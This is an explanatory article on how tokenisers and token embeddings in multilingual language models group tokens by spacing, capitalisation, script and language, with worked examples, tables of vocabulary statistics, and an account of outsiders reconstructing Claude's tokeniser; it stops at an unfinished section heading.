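# Surface form, script and language clusters in multilingual token embeddings

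## What is a token embedding, and what does a cluster of them mean?

A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict how a text continues. It computes with numbers, so the text must first be converted into numbers. A tokeniser, a separate program with a fixed vocabulary, splits the text into tokens. Each token is a string, often a word or part of a word, that the model handles as a single unit. The model's first layer then replaces each token with its token embedding, a list of numbers learned in training along with the rest of the model. This list is a vector, which can be pictured as a point in a space of several hundred or several thousand dimensions.

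Token embeddings form clusters. Tokens with similar meanings tend to lie near one another, and in some multilingual models a word lies near its translations. Tokens also cluster by leading space, capitalization, script (the writing system, such as Latin or Cyrillic) and language. If the English "dog" lies beside the Spanish "perro", the model may have a single concept for both, but the two vectors could also be close for other reasons. Judging between these explanations requires knowing fairly exactly what the vectors are.

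### From a sentence to rows of a matrix

The tokeniser of Google's open model Gemma 2 turns the sentence "This is a string, or is it?" into ten numbers, listed in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025). The symbol ␣ stands for a space, and most tokens inside a sentence begin with one.

| Token | start marker | This | ␣is | ␣a | ␣string | , | ␣or | ␣is | ␣it | ? |
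|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 2 | 1596 | 603 | 476 | 2067 | 235269 | 689 | 603 | 665 | 235336 |

Each number is the index of a row in the embedding matrix *E*, which has one row for every vocabulary entry and *d* columns, where *d* is the width of the model. The textbook chapter *Transformers* describes the lookup in two equivalent ways. For token 603, one can take row 603 directly, or multiply *E* by a "one-hot" vector, which is all zeros except for a single 1 at position 603. The zeros remove every other row from the sum, so the result is row 603. The second description shows that the rows are ordinary weights, which training can adjust like any others.

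The sentence is now ten rows of *d* numbers each. The token " is" occurs twice, and the lookup returns the same row both times because the model has not yet used any information about the neighbouring words.

Embedding tables are large. *Kronecker Embeddings* (Shravan, 2026) calculates that a table with 130,000 entries and a width of 4,096 has 537 million weights. Multilingual models need especially long tables. *Hyperpolyglot LLMs* (Wen-Yi and Mimno, 2023) reports that these usually have around 250,000 entries, compared with 32,000 to 65,000 for the monolingual models in its survey.

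### The number is arbitrary

The number assigned to each token is arbitrary. In Gemma 2, " is" has the number 603 and " it" has 665, but if one shuffled all the numbers and moved the embedding rows to match, the model would behave exactly as before. Schäfer, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) call the indices arbitrary for this reason in *On the Effect of (Near) Duplicate Subwords in Language Modelling*, and conclude that tokenisation removes the information about characters. "now" and "Now" share two of their three letters and nearly all of their meaning, but the model receives two unrelated row numbers. Similarly, the capitalised " It" has the number 1165 in Gemma 2, and neither 665 nor 1165 indicates that the token contains a *t*.

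The model therefore has to learn from usage what a reader can see in the spelling, separately for each entry. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) counts eleven entries for "apple" in GPT-4's vocabulary, so a model has to learn that word's spelling many times. The model also learns each form only from that form's own occurrences. Land and Meister (2026), in *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies*, point out that the rarer form of a common word can receive as few updates as a truly rare string.

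A cluster of token embeddings is some evidence of how people use those tokens. When the vectors for "now" and "Now" lie close together, their shared letters cannot be the direct cause, because the model never receives the letters as input. Something in how people use the two forms must have brought the vectors together during training.

### Input, output and context

A model also uses a second vector for each token, the output embedding, to predict the next token. After the last layer, the model has a vector *h* for the current position. It scores each vocabulary entry *i* as a possible next token by taking the inner product of *h* with that entry's output embedding *w*ᵢ. The softmax then turns these scores into probabilities.

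The input and output vectors may come from the same table. *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* (2016) recommended this, calling it weight tying, because it improved the predictions of the networks of the time and saved parameters. The saving is considerable in small models. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia, the two matrices make up over 73% of all parameters, according to *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026). GPT-2, BERT and Gemma are tied, while Llama 3, OLMo 2 and DeepSeek-V3 are untied, meaning they have two separate tables. Qwen3 models are tied up to 4 billion parameters and untied from 8 billion upwards. The description of tying in *Transformers* as the more common choice therefore no longer fits large models.

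Tying also changes when training updates a row. *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training* (Papadimitriou and Prince, 2025) notes that a separate input row gets a training signal only from text that contains its token. A tied row also gets one from every prediction, because the model scores the whole vocabulary each time.

Token embeddings also differ from the contextual vectors of the later layers, where a mechanism called attention copies information from one position to another, so the two occurrences of " is" in the example soon have different vectors. The vector at a position still mostly represents the current token in the early layers, but usually represents the next token near the top. A cluster in the embedding matrix groups vocabulary entries regardless of the sentence they occur in, unlike a cluster of contextual vectors, which groups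 words in particular sentences.

### Measuring closeness

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. Singh (2024), in *Natural Language Processing*, a set of lecture slides, defines it as the inner product of two vectors divided by their lengths:

cos(*v*, *w*) = (*v* · *w*) / (|*v*| |*w*|)

In a made-up two-dimensional example, "now" has the vector (3, 4), "Now" has (4, 3) and "river" has (4, −3). All three vectors have length 5. For "now" and "Now", the inner product is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24, and the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. For "now" and "river", the inner product is 12 − 12 = 0, so the vectors are orthogonal (at a right angle). If "Now" were twice as long, at (8, 6), its inner product with "now" would double to 48, but the cosine would stay at 0.96.

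Removing vector length from the comparison is useful because length can vary with token frequency. In the tied and output matrices of OLMo-1B, Lopardo and colleagues found that vectors grow longer with token frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences in their sample, then get shorter for the most frequent tokens. An inner product depends on length, so it would partly measure how common the two tokens are.

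Cosine also has a weakness, which is that adding the same vector to every embedding changes it. If we add 10 to every number in the example, "now" becomes (13, 14) and "river" becomes (14, 7). The difference between the two vectors stays the same, but their cosine rises from 0 to about 0.94. Real embedding matrices often have a shared component of this kind, which researchers call anisotropy. Shravan therefore subtracts the average vector before computing any cosine. Among the six models in that comparison, GPT-OSS-120B had about sixty times as much anisotropy as the next highest. A raw cosine of 0.9 is hard to interpret without knowing the typical cosine between two random tokens in the same matrix.

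That baseline also changes with tying, and the direction of the change depends on the matrix. Tying lowered the typical cosine among output vectors in the small models of *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026). *Representational Capacity* (2026) found the opposite pattern among input vectors. Nearly all the models whose vectors were furthest from orthogonal were tied, though a few tied models were exceptions. It is therefore unsafe to compare cosines between a tied and an untied model.

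*Representational Capacity* reports that the input and output vectors of the same token are largely orthogonal in untied models. For the untied OLMo-1B, Lopardo and colleagues give a mean cosine of 0.012. The two matrices could still hold the same arrangement of tokens, with one rotated relative to the other. Lopardo and colleagues therefore fitted the best rotation from one matrix to the other, which raised the mean cosine to 0.440, and then the best linear map of any kind, which raised it to 0.574. The two arrangements are partly similar, but substantial differences remain that no linear map can remove.

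The tied embedding matrix of OLMo-1B is more similar to the untied version's output matrix than to its input matrix. After a linear map, the similarity was 0.719 for the output matrix and 0.525 for the input matrix. Comparing GPT-Neo with Pythia gave the same ordering, with 0.637 for output and 0.507 for input. The OLMo comparison is not perfectly clean because the two runs used different versions of the training data, but it suggests that neighbourhoods in a tied matrix reflect which tokens compete as predictions more than how the model processes them as input.

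### Three ways to say that vectors cluster

Papers say that embeddings "cluster" on the strength of quite different measurements.

A token's nearest neighbours are the tokens whose vectors have the highest cosine with its own. Shravan found that in DeepSeek-V3-Base, the five nearest neighbours of "run" are all variants of "run" in spacing, capitals or punctuation, and do not include "running" or "ran". Because neighbours are ranked, every token has a nearest one, even when no other vector is close to its own.

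Linear separability concerns the whole matrix. Two groups of vectors are linearly separable if a flat boundary can divide them, meaning that some weighted sum of the coordinates is above a threshold for one group and below it for the other. Researchers fit this boundary with logistic regression and score it by the share of tokens that fall on the correct side. They must score it on tokens left out of the fit, because in a space of *d* dimensions a flat boundary can divide *d* + 1 points in general position under any labeling. Wen-Yi and Mimno held out a tenth of the tokens at a time and used balanced groups, so that guessing would score 50%.

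Two groups of tokens can be highly separable even when a token's nearest neighbours belong to the other group. For example, suppose "water" has the vector (1, 10), its Russian translation "вода" has (−1, 10), "seven" has (1, −10) and the Russian "семь" has (−1, −10). The sign of the first coordinate separates Latin from Cyrillic perfectly, but script has almost no effect on which tokens are neighbours. The cosine of "water" with "вода" is 0.98, and with "seven" it is −0.98. Wen-Yi and Mimno found a similar pattern in the multilingual model mT5, while in another, XLM-R, neighbours mostly shared a script.

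A method such as UMAP places each vector on a two-dimensional map, keeping neighbours together where possible, and the reader looks for separate groups of points. The map does not provide a numerical measurement, and it can show gaps that do not exist in the full space. It is useful for noticing patterns that a neighbour count or a classifier can then test.

### Script is not language

Any test of this sort needs labels, and language labels are hard to assign. The string "war" is an English noun and also a German verb form meaning "was". A vocabulary with an entry for "war" has one row for it, and English and German text both train that row, so no single language is the correct label. Dictionaries don't solve the problem, since Wen-Yi and Mimno could find only about 40% of mT5's entries and 48% of XLM-R's in a large multilingual dictionary collection.

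They labelled tokens by script instead. The Unicode standard gives every character a name, such as "Latin small letter a", and a program can read the script from that name. Each token gets the category that most of its characters belong to, so "doesn't" counts as Latin despite the apostrophe. Numbers, punctuation and symbols have their own categories. The procedure is quick and easy to repeat.

However, separating tokens by script is different from separating them by language. The label "Latin" covers English, German, Turkish, Vietnamese and Swahili, while Japanese text falls under three labels because it mixes hiragana, katakana and Chinese characters. Separating scripts comes close to separating languages only where a script belongs almost entirely to one language, as Hangul does to Korean. Wen-Yi and Mimno base their statement that XLM-R's embeddings "encode language" on the separation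 of writing systems, which doesn't show whether German and English tokens lie apart.

### One group, several explanations

Suppose the embeddings of "und", "der" and "nicht" are close together. All three tokens are function words, so the group could reflect grammar. They are also German, in Latin script, lower case and extremely frequent, and any of these properties would predict the same group.

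Papadimitriou and Prince show that the distances between word vectors reflect several properties at once, even within English. They compared the distances in the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model with those that different hypotheses predict, for example 0 for two words of the same part of speech and 1 otherwise. The distances agreed to some degree with human ratings of similarity, part of speech, verb classes and frequency rank. The agreement also depended on which aspect of meaning people rated. The distances correlated at 0.56 with ratings of similarity, as between "car" and "truck", but only at 0.21 with ratings of relatedness, as between "car" and "road".

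The experiments could not separate the effect of frequency from that of the other properties. Function words settled early in training, but they are also the most frequent words, so either their grammatical role or their frequency could be responsible. The problem is harder in a multilingual matrix because script and language also vary, and both are related to frequency. Georgian tokens, for example, are written in a script that hardly any other language uses, and they are rare in most training corpora. A tight cluster of them could result from the language, the script or the small amount of text they were trained on.

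## Why does one word get several vocabulary entries?

A program builds a tokeniser's vocabulary from counts of strings in a large body of text. It treats "now", " now" and "Now" as three different strings, and each one that occurs often enough gets an entry. A common English word can therefore have six entries, which differ in capitalisation and in whether they begin with a space.

### How a tokeniser learns its vocabulary

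The two usual tokenisation methods are byte-pair encoding (BPE) and Unigram. *Improving Tokenisation by Alternative Treatment of Spaces* (Gow-Smith, Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues, 2022) sets out both as short algorithms. BPE starts with a vocabulary of single characters. It finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in the training text, joins them into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size.

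Before the counting starts, a rule-based step called pretokenisation cuts the text into short pieces, and no token can span two pieces. The usual rule is to cut just before each space, so a space can only be the first character of a token.

Suppose a tiny corpus, once split into pieces, contains "␣to" six times, "to" twice, "␣be" four times, "be" once and "␣not" three times. The forms without a space might come from the start of a line or just after a quotation mark. The first four merges are as follows.

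| Merge | Most frequent pair | Count | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | t + o | 8 | to |
| 2 | ␣ + to | 6 | ␣to |
| 3 | b + e | 5 | be |
| 4 | ␣ + be | 4 | ␣be |

The vocabulary now has two entries for "to" and two for "be". The program built the more common "␣to" by joining a space to "to", and the unspaced "to" stays in the vocabulary. If the counts had been different, the program might have joined the space to the "t" first. It could then have built "␣to" without first making "to", and the unspaced form would have got an entry only if it occurred often enough itself.

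Real tokenisers perform tens of thousands of merges, enough to turn most common words into single tokens. Near the point where merging stops, the results look arbitrary. In an example from *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025), the number 127 is one token, while 677 and 804 are two tokens each.

Unigram works in the opposite direction. It starts with every substring of the training text, again allowing a space only at the front, and estimates a probability for each. It then repeatedly removes the substring whose removal least worsens the fit to the text, until the vocabulary reaches the chosen size. To tokenise a word, it picks the split whose pieces have the highest product of probabilities. If "together" has a probability of 0.0001, "to" 0.02 and "gether" 0.001, it keeps "together" as a single token, because 0.02 × 0.001 is only 0.00002.

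Unigram also produces duplicates, because when the spaced and unspaced forms of a word are both frequent, removing either one worsens the model's fit to the training text. Unigram is less common in practice, which Land and Pinter (2026), in *Which Pieces Does Unigram Tokenization Really Need?*, attribute to its complicated implementation, which has largely confined it to the SentencePiece software package.

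### The space belongs to the next word

In cl100k, the GPT-4 tokeniser, "to be or not to be" becomes six tokens: "to", "␣be", "␣or", "␣not", "␣to" and "␣be". Both occurrences of "be" share a vocabulary entry, but the two occurrences of "to" have different entries because only the second follows a space. Attaching each space to the word after it saves tokens, since the line would take eleven if every space were a separate token.

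The character before a word therefore determines which embedding row the model looks up. A word after a line break, an opening bracket or a quotation mark gets the unspaced row. The standard implementation that Gow-Smith and colleagues describe adds a space symbol at the start of every sentence, which would give both occurrences of "to" in this example the same entry. The added symbol doesn't change the entry for a word that follows a bracket in mid-sentence.

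Some tokenisers instead mark every piece of a word after the first. *Lost in Space Marking* (Jacobs and Pinter, 2022) lists BERT and its multilingual version among them. A whole word then has the same form after a space as after a bracket, but a piece still has a different form at the start of a word than later in it. Gow-Smith and colleagues found that BERT splits "beatable" into "beat" and "able", and "unbeatable" into "un", "beat" and "able". The first "beat" has the ID 3786 and the second has 19442, so the tokenisation gives the model no link between them.

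### Capitals

Capitalization also adds entries. "the", "The" and "THE" are usually three entries, and each can occur with or without a leading space, which makes six.

Many words have fewer than six entries because their rarer forms don't get their own tokens, so the tokeniser builds them from pieces. *Attention is Case-Sensitive* (2026) lists the splits for several open models. Llama 3 has single tokens for "running" and "Running", but splits "RUNNING" into "RUN" and "NING". Gemma 2 keeps "RUNNING" whole, Gemma 3 splits it as Llama 3 does, and Mistral splits it into three pieces. Llama 3 splits "unbelievably" into "un", "belie" and "vably", and "UNBELIEVABLY" into "UN", "BEL", "IE", "V", "AB" and "LY", so the two forms have no tokens in common.

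*Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* (2024) counted duplicates in GPT-4o's vocabulary, starting from 200,000 entries. Stripping spaces and other non-alphabetic characters left 91,206 distinct strings, and lower-casing these left 72,151. Much of the first drop is probably not duplication, since this kind of cleaning also deletes numbers, punctuation and perhaps tokens in other scripts. Lower-casing removed about a fifth of the cleaned strings, each of which differed from another only in its capitals.

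### How much of a vocabulary repeats itself

Land and Meister looked up the 10,000 most frequent English words in cl100k's vocabulary. It stores 3,784 of them whole, in an average of 4.2 forms each, and 771 appear in all six forms. Together, the 3,784 words take up nearly 16,000 entries, or about 16% of the 100,277 entries that the University of New Mexico's *LLM literacy series* gives as cl100k's total.

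Land and Meister found 5,178 words that are a single token in one form and several tokens in the other. The split form has two pieces in 89% of these cases and more in the rest. For example, "␣together" may be one entry, while the same word without a space becomes "to" and "gether". To compare the two forms, one must first decide how to combine the vectors of the pieces into one. Studies that compare only single-token pairs leave such words out.

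To compare duplication across languages, Land and Meister trained separate tokenisers on 5 GB of web text in each of six languages, all with vocabularies of 34,685 entries. The table gives the share of entries in the BPE vocabularies that differ from another entry only by a leading space or only by capitalisation.

| | English | German | Finnish | Russian | Arabic | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
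| Space pairs | 25.3% | 26.6% | 26.6% | 19.3% | 20.4% | 38.8% |
| Case pairs | 37.4% | 30.3% | 23.9% | 17.4% | 2.1% | 3.5% |

The percentages include both members of each pair, so the English figure of 25.3% means that about one entry in eight is a repeat. An entry may also appear in both rows. The averages were almost the same under a Unigram-type method (26.5% for spaces and 19.9% for capitals) as under BPE (26.1% and 19.1%). The duplication therefore comes from the conventions for writing spaces and capitals, and the learning method has little effect on it.

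Arabic and Korean have no capitals, so their few case pairs presumably come from Latin-script words in the training text. The high space figure for Korean may be related to its short tokens, which average 2.3 characters, compared with about 4.5 for English. A short string is more likely to occur both at the start of a word and inside one.

Gow-Smith and colleagues reported lower rates for English, 8.7% for BPE and 9.1% for Unigram, mostly because they counted only one member of each pair. Their vocabularies also had only 16,000 entries, which probably left less room for second forms.

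### Earlier remedies

The simplest remedy for the space problem is to make every space its own token, as Gow-Smith and colleagues did with both BPE and Unigram. They compared the resulting splits with the true boundaries between meaningful parts of words in four English datasets. The average F1, which penalises both missed and extra boundaries, rose from 43.0 to 50.9 for BPE and from 59.7 to 62.4 for Unigram. Prefixed words improved the most. For example, ordinary Unigram splits "unicycle" into "␣un", "i" and "cycle", while the modified version splits it into "uni" and "cycle".

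Separate space tokens make sequences longer, so Gow-Smith and colleagues also tried deleting them after the split. *Word Boundary Information Isn't Useful for Encoder Language Models* argues for leaving this information out of encoders, which are models like BERT that read text but don't have to write it. A model that generates text still needs a way to produce spaces.

The remedies for capitals come mostly from machine translation. *UniCase* (2020) describes two of them. Inline casing lower-cases the text and puts a tag before each word that had capitals, so "now" and "NOW" share an entry and differ only in the tag. Case factors build the vector itself from two parts, one for the lower-case token and one for its casing. "Now" and "now" then agree in most of their coordinates before any training, so their closeness would not show how people use them. Semenov and Popel, in *InCa and InDia*,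 keep a dictionary of each word's most frequent casing and tag only departures from it, so they would tag "paris" but not "Paris".

*TokenMonster*, an open-source tokeniser, uses special tokens to reduce the duplicate entries caused by spaces and capitals. Marker tokens from a reversible encoding called *capcode* (2023) indicate upper case. "Forward-delete" tokens cancel the character after them, so a word can use its spaced entry where the text has no space. The developer's documentation claims that vocabularies can shrink by 75% or more, but this figure seems to cover the whole design, which also uses a different method to search for splits.

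Modern language models have adopted little of this, according to Land and Meister. The closest precedent they name for their method is Schuster and Nakajima's 2012 scheme for Japanese and Korean voice search, which marked whether each piece had a space to its left or right. Those marks recorded literal spaces, so a word's form could still change with its surroundings.

### Marking words instead of spaces

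Land and Meister add a boundary marker (•) to the vocabulary and place it on both sides of every word, whether or not there is a space. Their example sentence is "Ash caught 3 SolidGoldMagikarp. WOW!", in which "SolidGoldMagikarp" represents words with capitals in the middle. The table shows how the fullest version of the scheme encodes this sentence. Two more tokens, TITLE and UPPER, mark an initial capital and all capitals respectively.

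| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Original | Ash␣caught␣3␣SolidGoldMagikarp.␣WOW! |
| Place markers | •Ash•␣•caught•␣•3•␣•SolidGoldMagikarp•.•␣•WOW•! |
| Remove single spaces between markers | •Ash••caught••3••SolidGoldMagikarp•.••WOW•! |
| Replace capitals with codes | TITLE•ash••caught••3••SolidGoldMagikarp•.•UPPER•wow•! |

To recover the text, a program replaces each pair of adjacent markers with a space and deletes any remaining markers. Two markers count as adjacent even if a case code stands between them, so ".•UPPER•wow" still yields a space before "WOW".

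Numbers and punctuation have a marker only on a side that borders a space, so the full stop has one on its right and the exclamation mark has none. If both sides were always marked, the string "the," would become •the••,• and decoding would wrongly insert a space before the comma.

The case codes apply only where lower-casing is reversible. "SolidGoldMagikarp" keeps its capitals, since neither code could restore them. The Turkish capital İ also stays unchanged, because its lower-case form does not convert back to it.

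Both "to"s in "to be or not to be" now become •to•, and a "to" after a quotation mark does too. The share of space pairs falls to zero in every language because no entry can begin with a space that stands for a word boundary.

Other duplicates remain because only the first and last pieces of a split word carry markers. A string such as "ing" can therefore have up to four entries, with a marker on the left, the right, both sides or neither. Land and Meister consider this arguably desirable, since "ing" at the end of a word often means something different from "ing" in the middle. Punctuation marks and numbers also occur with and without markers.

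In English, adding the case codes only slightly reduced the share of entries in case pairs, from 35.8% with the same markers but no codes to 33.6%. The learning algorithm can merge a code with the word after it, and does so for frequent words like "The", which recreates the separate entry that the codes were meant to remove.

The scheme also does not reduce the number of tokens a text needs. When only words were marked, each token covered on average 9.3% fewer characters of unseen text than under the leading-space convention, because the spaces around numbers and punctuation still needed their own tokens. Marking punctuation too reduced this loss to 2.2%, and also marking numbers reduced it to 0.5%. Case codes made almost no further difference.

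Duplicate entries can easily distort a test, as one of Land and Meister's measurements shows. They scored how well a tokeniser's splits of English words match the words' meaningful parts, counting a word left whole as correct. The same ordinary BPE tokeniser scored 0.19 on words without a leading space and 0.70 when they added one, because many more words are single tokens in the spaced form. Any study that looks up a word in a vocabulary has to choose between the two forms, and its result may depend on that choice.

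### Does removing duplicates give a better model?

Land and Meister trained language models with 298 million parameters in English, Russian and Korean, using three random seeds for each tokeniser. They measured bits per byte, the average number of bits a model needs to predict each byte of unseen text. Lower is better, and scores can be compared across tokenisers that split the same text into different numbers of tokens. The BPE results below show the marker schemes as differences from the ordinary convention.

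| Scheme | English | Russian | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading space | 0.8853 | 0.5503 | 0.8543 |
| Markers on words | −0.0085 | −0.0071 | +0.0003 |
| Also on punctuation and numbers | −0.0053 | −0.0068 | +0.0003 |
| Also case codes | −0.0060 | −0.0081 | +0.0003 |

All the English and Russian improvements were statistically significant, but the Korean differences were not. The gains were small, about 1% in English and at most 1.7% in Russian, where the Unigram-type tokeniser with case codes did best. Compression cannot explain these gains, because the best result among the English BPE models came from marking words alone. That scheme had the worst compression, so a fixed number of training tokens covered less text.

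Merging duplicate entries may have made better use of the training data, but Land and Meister are cautious about this explanation because their markers have two effects. For whole words, the markers pool occurrences that the old convention had divided between rows. For pieces of words, they add information about position, which may help the model distinguish different uses of a string but may also spread the training over more rows. The experiment does not measure how much each effect contributed.

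Korean had the highest share of space pairs of the six languages, so it should have gained the most if duplication were the whole problem, but it did not. Perhaps its duplicates are mostly pieces of words, for which the scheme replaces two forms with as many as four. Land and Meister leave the reason open. They also tested only one model size, and trained the English models on a different collection of text from the other two.

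Removing duplicates might also free entries for another language. Land and Meister tested this with joint vocabularies for English and Korean. In the largest test, with 64,000 learned entries and text that was 80% English, the full scheme used 1,374 fewer entries for Latin script and 1,034 more for Hangul, the Korean script. That increased the number of Hangul entries by under 4%. Without the case codes the gain was only 594 entries, as one would expect, since only Latin script has capitals. Yet each token covered 1.6% fewer characters of Korean text than before, so the extra entries did not make up for the loss caused by the markers. In a smaller BPE vocabulary trained on equal amounts of the two languages, the full scheme added just five Hangul entries.

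### What outsiders have inferred about Claude

Land and Meister took the idea of boundary markers from attempts to reconstruct the tokeniser of Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic has not published that tokeniser, so nearly everything known about it is inferred. However, an article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread mentions that the tokeniser of a model under study had a special "Caps Lock" token. Because of this, when a prompt ended with the "N" of "NDAG", the model produced the remaining capitals as the single lower-case token "dag".

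Outsiders have inferred the rest from the service's behaviour. Rando and Tramèr, in *The Worst (But Only) Claude 3 Tokenizer*, asked Claude 3 to repeat text and watched the network traffic, which delivered one token at a time. Later projects, including *Reverse-Engineering an Offline Estimator for Anthropic's Token Counter* and Sander Land's program *ctok*, send strings to Anthropic's token-counting service and work backwards from the totals. In Land's reconstruction, Claude's text has markers at the beginning and end of words, and separate codes for an initial capital and for all capitals.

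For the models from Claude 3 to Opus 4.6, *ctok* gives the correct token count for all but one of 962,054 texts in 350 languages. Those texts are a weak test because Land used them to find the vocabulary, but *ctok* was also correct on all 272 documents in two held-out sets, both drawn from collections of program code. A correct count does not show where the tokens begin and end, and *ctok* presents its splits only as one possibility that fits the count.

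A reconstruction also applies only to particular versions. In *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, Willison quotes Anthropic as saying that Opus 4.7's new tokeniser produces roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens for the same input, and he measured 1.46 times as many on that model's system prompt. In *ctok*, "hello" is one token for the older models but two, "h" and "ello", for Opus 4.8.

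If the reconstruction is right, Claude's vocabulary does not have separate entries for whole words with and without a leading space, so its embedding matrix lacks one of the most common kinds of near duplicate. Token counts don't reveal how its embedding vectors are arranged. Researchers can compare the vectors of spaced and unspaced entries only in models with public weights, most of which keep the leading-space convention.

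## How does a tokeniser divide its vocabulary among scripts and languages?

BPE builds its vocabulary by counting strings, which is why "now" and "␣now" get separate entries. It has no quota for scripts or languages, so a script's share of the vocabulary depends on how much text it contributes, how many merges the vocabulary has room for, and which merges the pretokeniser allows.

### Training text and vocabulary size

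In *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's*, Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026) trained their tokeniser on 120 million characters of English, 30 million for each of 22 languages of India, 10 million for each of about 56 major world languages, and 2 million for every other language. A string in a language with 2 million characters must therefore be sixty times as frequent in its own text as an English string is in English text to get the same priority for merging. With a vocabulary of 262,144 entries, the tokeniser needed 0.14 times as many tokens as GPT-4o's for Santali, an Indian language with its own script, but 1.19 times as many for German.

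Changing the mix of training text at a fixed vocabulary size mostly moves entries from one language to another. A later version of Arimbur and colleagues' tokeniser, with 200,019 entries, still needed more tokens than GPT-4o's on 44 languages. When they tripled the text for those languages, the new version overtook GPT-4o's tokeniser on 33 languages but fell behind it on eight others, including Greek, Finnish and Korean. Equal amounts of text don't produce equal shares of the vocabulary. In Land and Meister's joint vocabularies, an even mix of English and Korean text produced 21,530 Latin entries and 40,557 Hangul entries, while a mix with 80% English produced 34,065 Latin and 28,028 Hangul entries.

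A larger vocabulary leaves more merges for less frequent strings. With 65,536 entries, the first tokeniser of Arimbur and colleagues needed fewer tokens than GPT-4o's on 50 of 204 languages, and with 262,144 entries it needed fewer on 170. *Explaining and Mitigating* (2025) likewise found that differences in compression between languages shrink as vocabularies grow. But a larger vocabulary helps little with a script that barely appears in the training text. In *The African Language Tax* (2026), token counts for N'Ko, a West African script, differed by only 3.4% across ten tokenisers, even though the largest had about 262,000 entries.

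### Shares in open vocabularies

In *Qtok*, Chelombitko, Safronov and Komissarov (2024) classified the entries of 13 open tokenisers by the Unicode names of their characters. The table adds up their main categories for four of the larger vocabularies.

| | Llama 3 | Qwen | Command R | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin | 60.0% | 48.9% | 68.1% | 72.1% |
| Cyrillic | 4.9% | 2.6% | 9.8% | 5.0% |
| Chinese characters | 2.8% | 16.7% | 7.1% | 7.5% |
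| Arabic | 2.8% | 2.3% | 2.6% | 2.3% |
| Greek | 1.0% | 0.01% | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| Entries counted | 126,784 | 150,307 | 253,266 | 255,999 |

The rest consists of other scripts, punctuation, digits, strings from program code and small groups such as single Latin letters. For Llama 3, the percentages correspond to about 76,000 Latin entries, 6,300 Cyrillic, 3,600 Chinese, 3,600 Arabic and 1,300 Greek. *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026) lists Llama 3.2 and SmolLM3 among the models that inherited this vocabulary.

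These shares don't show how many entries a single language uses, since many languages draw on the Latin ones. *Tokka-Bench* (Gubler, 2026) therefore counts the distinct tokens that appear in 2 MB of text in each language. The Chinese text used 42,000 distinct tokens from the vocabulary of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, but only 6,500 from GPT-2's. On average, a language used 5.3% of Gemma 3's vocabulary, or about 13,900 entries, and 16.8% of GPT-2's much smaller vocabulary, or about 8,400. Each language has only one sample, and 2 MB holds far fewer characters of Chinese than of English, so the counts are better for comparing tokenisers than for comparing languages.

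### Words, syllables or letters

BPE builds long tokens by merging shorter ones, so a script with few merges has mostly short tokens. *Introducing tokka-bench* (Gubler, 2025) gives the example of Khmer, whose tokens are more likely to be letters or pairs of consonants than whole words. A word split this way has no single embedding row to store its meaning. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) found that recent models such as Qwen3.5 still need disproportionately many tokens for languages in non-Latin scripts, although the gap has narrowed for several of these languages since Qwen3.

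Pretokenisation can also keep a language's vocabulary entries short, however much text the language contributes. GPT-2's rule treats the vowel signs of Indian scripts as non-letters and cuts words at them. It splits हिन्दी ("Hindi") into six pieces, three letters and three marks, so no entry can contain the whole word.

In *BPE Stays on SCRIPT*, Land and Arnett (2025) measured the effect by training tokenisers with 256,000 merges on the same multilingual text. Hindi tokens averaged 2.0 characters under GPT-4's rule, which also splits Hindi at these marks, and 3.1 under GPT-4o's. English tokens averaged 4.6 or 4.7 characters under either rule.

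In scripts without spaces, cutting text only at spaces could leave a whole sentence as one piece. Arimbur and colleagues cut Chinese and Japanese text into chunks of at most three characters, and Thai, Khmer and similar scripts into chunks of at most six letters, which limits the length of a vocabulary entry.

Another experiment added a second stage of training in which merges could cross spaces, so that "of the" could become a single token. At the same vocabulary size, this reduced the number of tokens for English by 14% but raised it for Khmer by 15%. The multi-word tokens replaced the last ordinary merges, and Khmer, which doesn't put spaces between words, gained little from them.

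### Why most tokens contain one script

Most words contain a single script, and a tokeniser that cuts at spaces can only merge within a word, so its vocabulary largely separates by script. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* removes nine writing systems from GPT-4o's vocabulary, reducing it from 200,019 entries to 131,072, and reports that compression of English, European languages and code stayed the same.

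Tokens with two scripts are still possible where text mixes scripts without a space, as in the Japanese verb 食べる ("eat"), which begins with a Chinese character and ends with two hiragana letters. Land and Arnett's method, SCRIPT, prevents such tokens. It represents each character by two starting tokens. The block token gives the character's script and type, such as "Cyrillic letter", and the index token gives its position in that block. The original version divides very large blocks, such as the Chinese one, and has 468 block tokens and 1,448 index tokens.

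SCRIPT then groups neighbouring characters of the same script and type, and BPE may merge only within a group. In the later version that Land and Meister describe, "Δx равно 3" ("Δx equals 3") forms five groups:

Δ | x | ␣равно | ␣ | 3

The tokeniser separates the Greek Δ from the Latin x in "Δx", even though there is no space between them. It joins a single space to a following word in a script that uses spaces, but not to a following number. Digits and common punctuation belong to a category that all scripts share, so the "3" in a Russian sentence is the same token as the "3" in an English one.

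A second rule allows a block token to merge at first only with the index token that completes its character. After that, only whole characters may merge with each other. Without this rule, BPE could join the end of one character to the beginning of the next.

The strict boundary reduces compression somewhat. With the same character encoding, SCRIPT's grouping needed about 4% more tokens for Chinese and 2% more for Japanese than GPT-4o's rule. Land and Arnett suggest that Chinese web text often mixes Chinese and Latin-script phrases, so GPT-4o's rule probably allowed some useful tokens that cross the boundary.

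### Tokens smaller than a character

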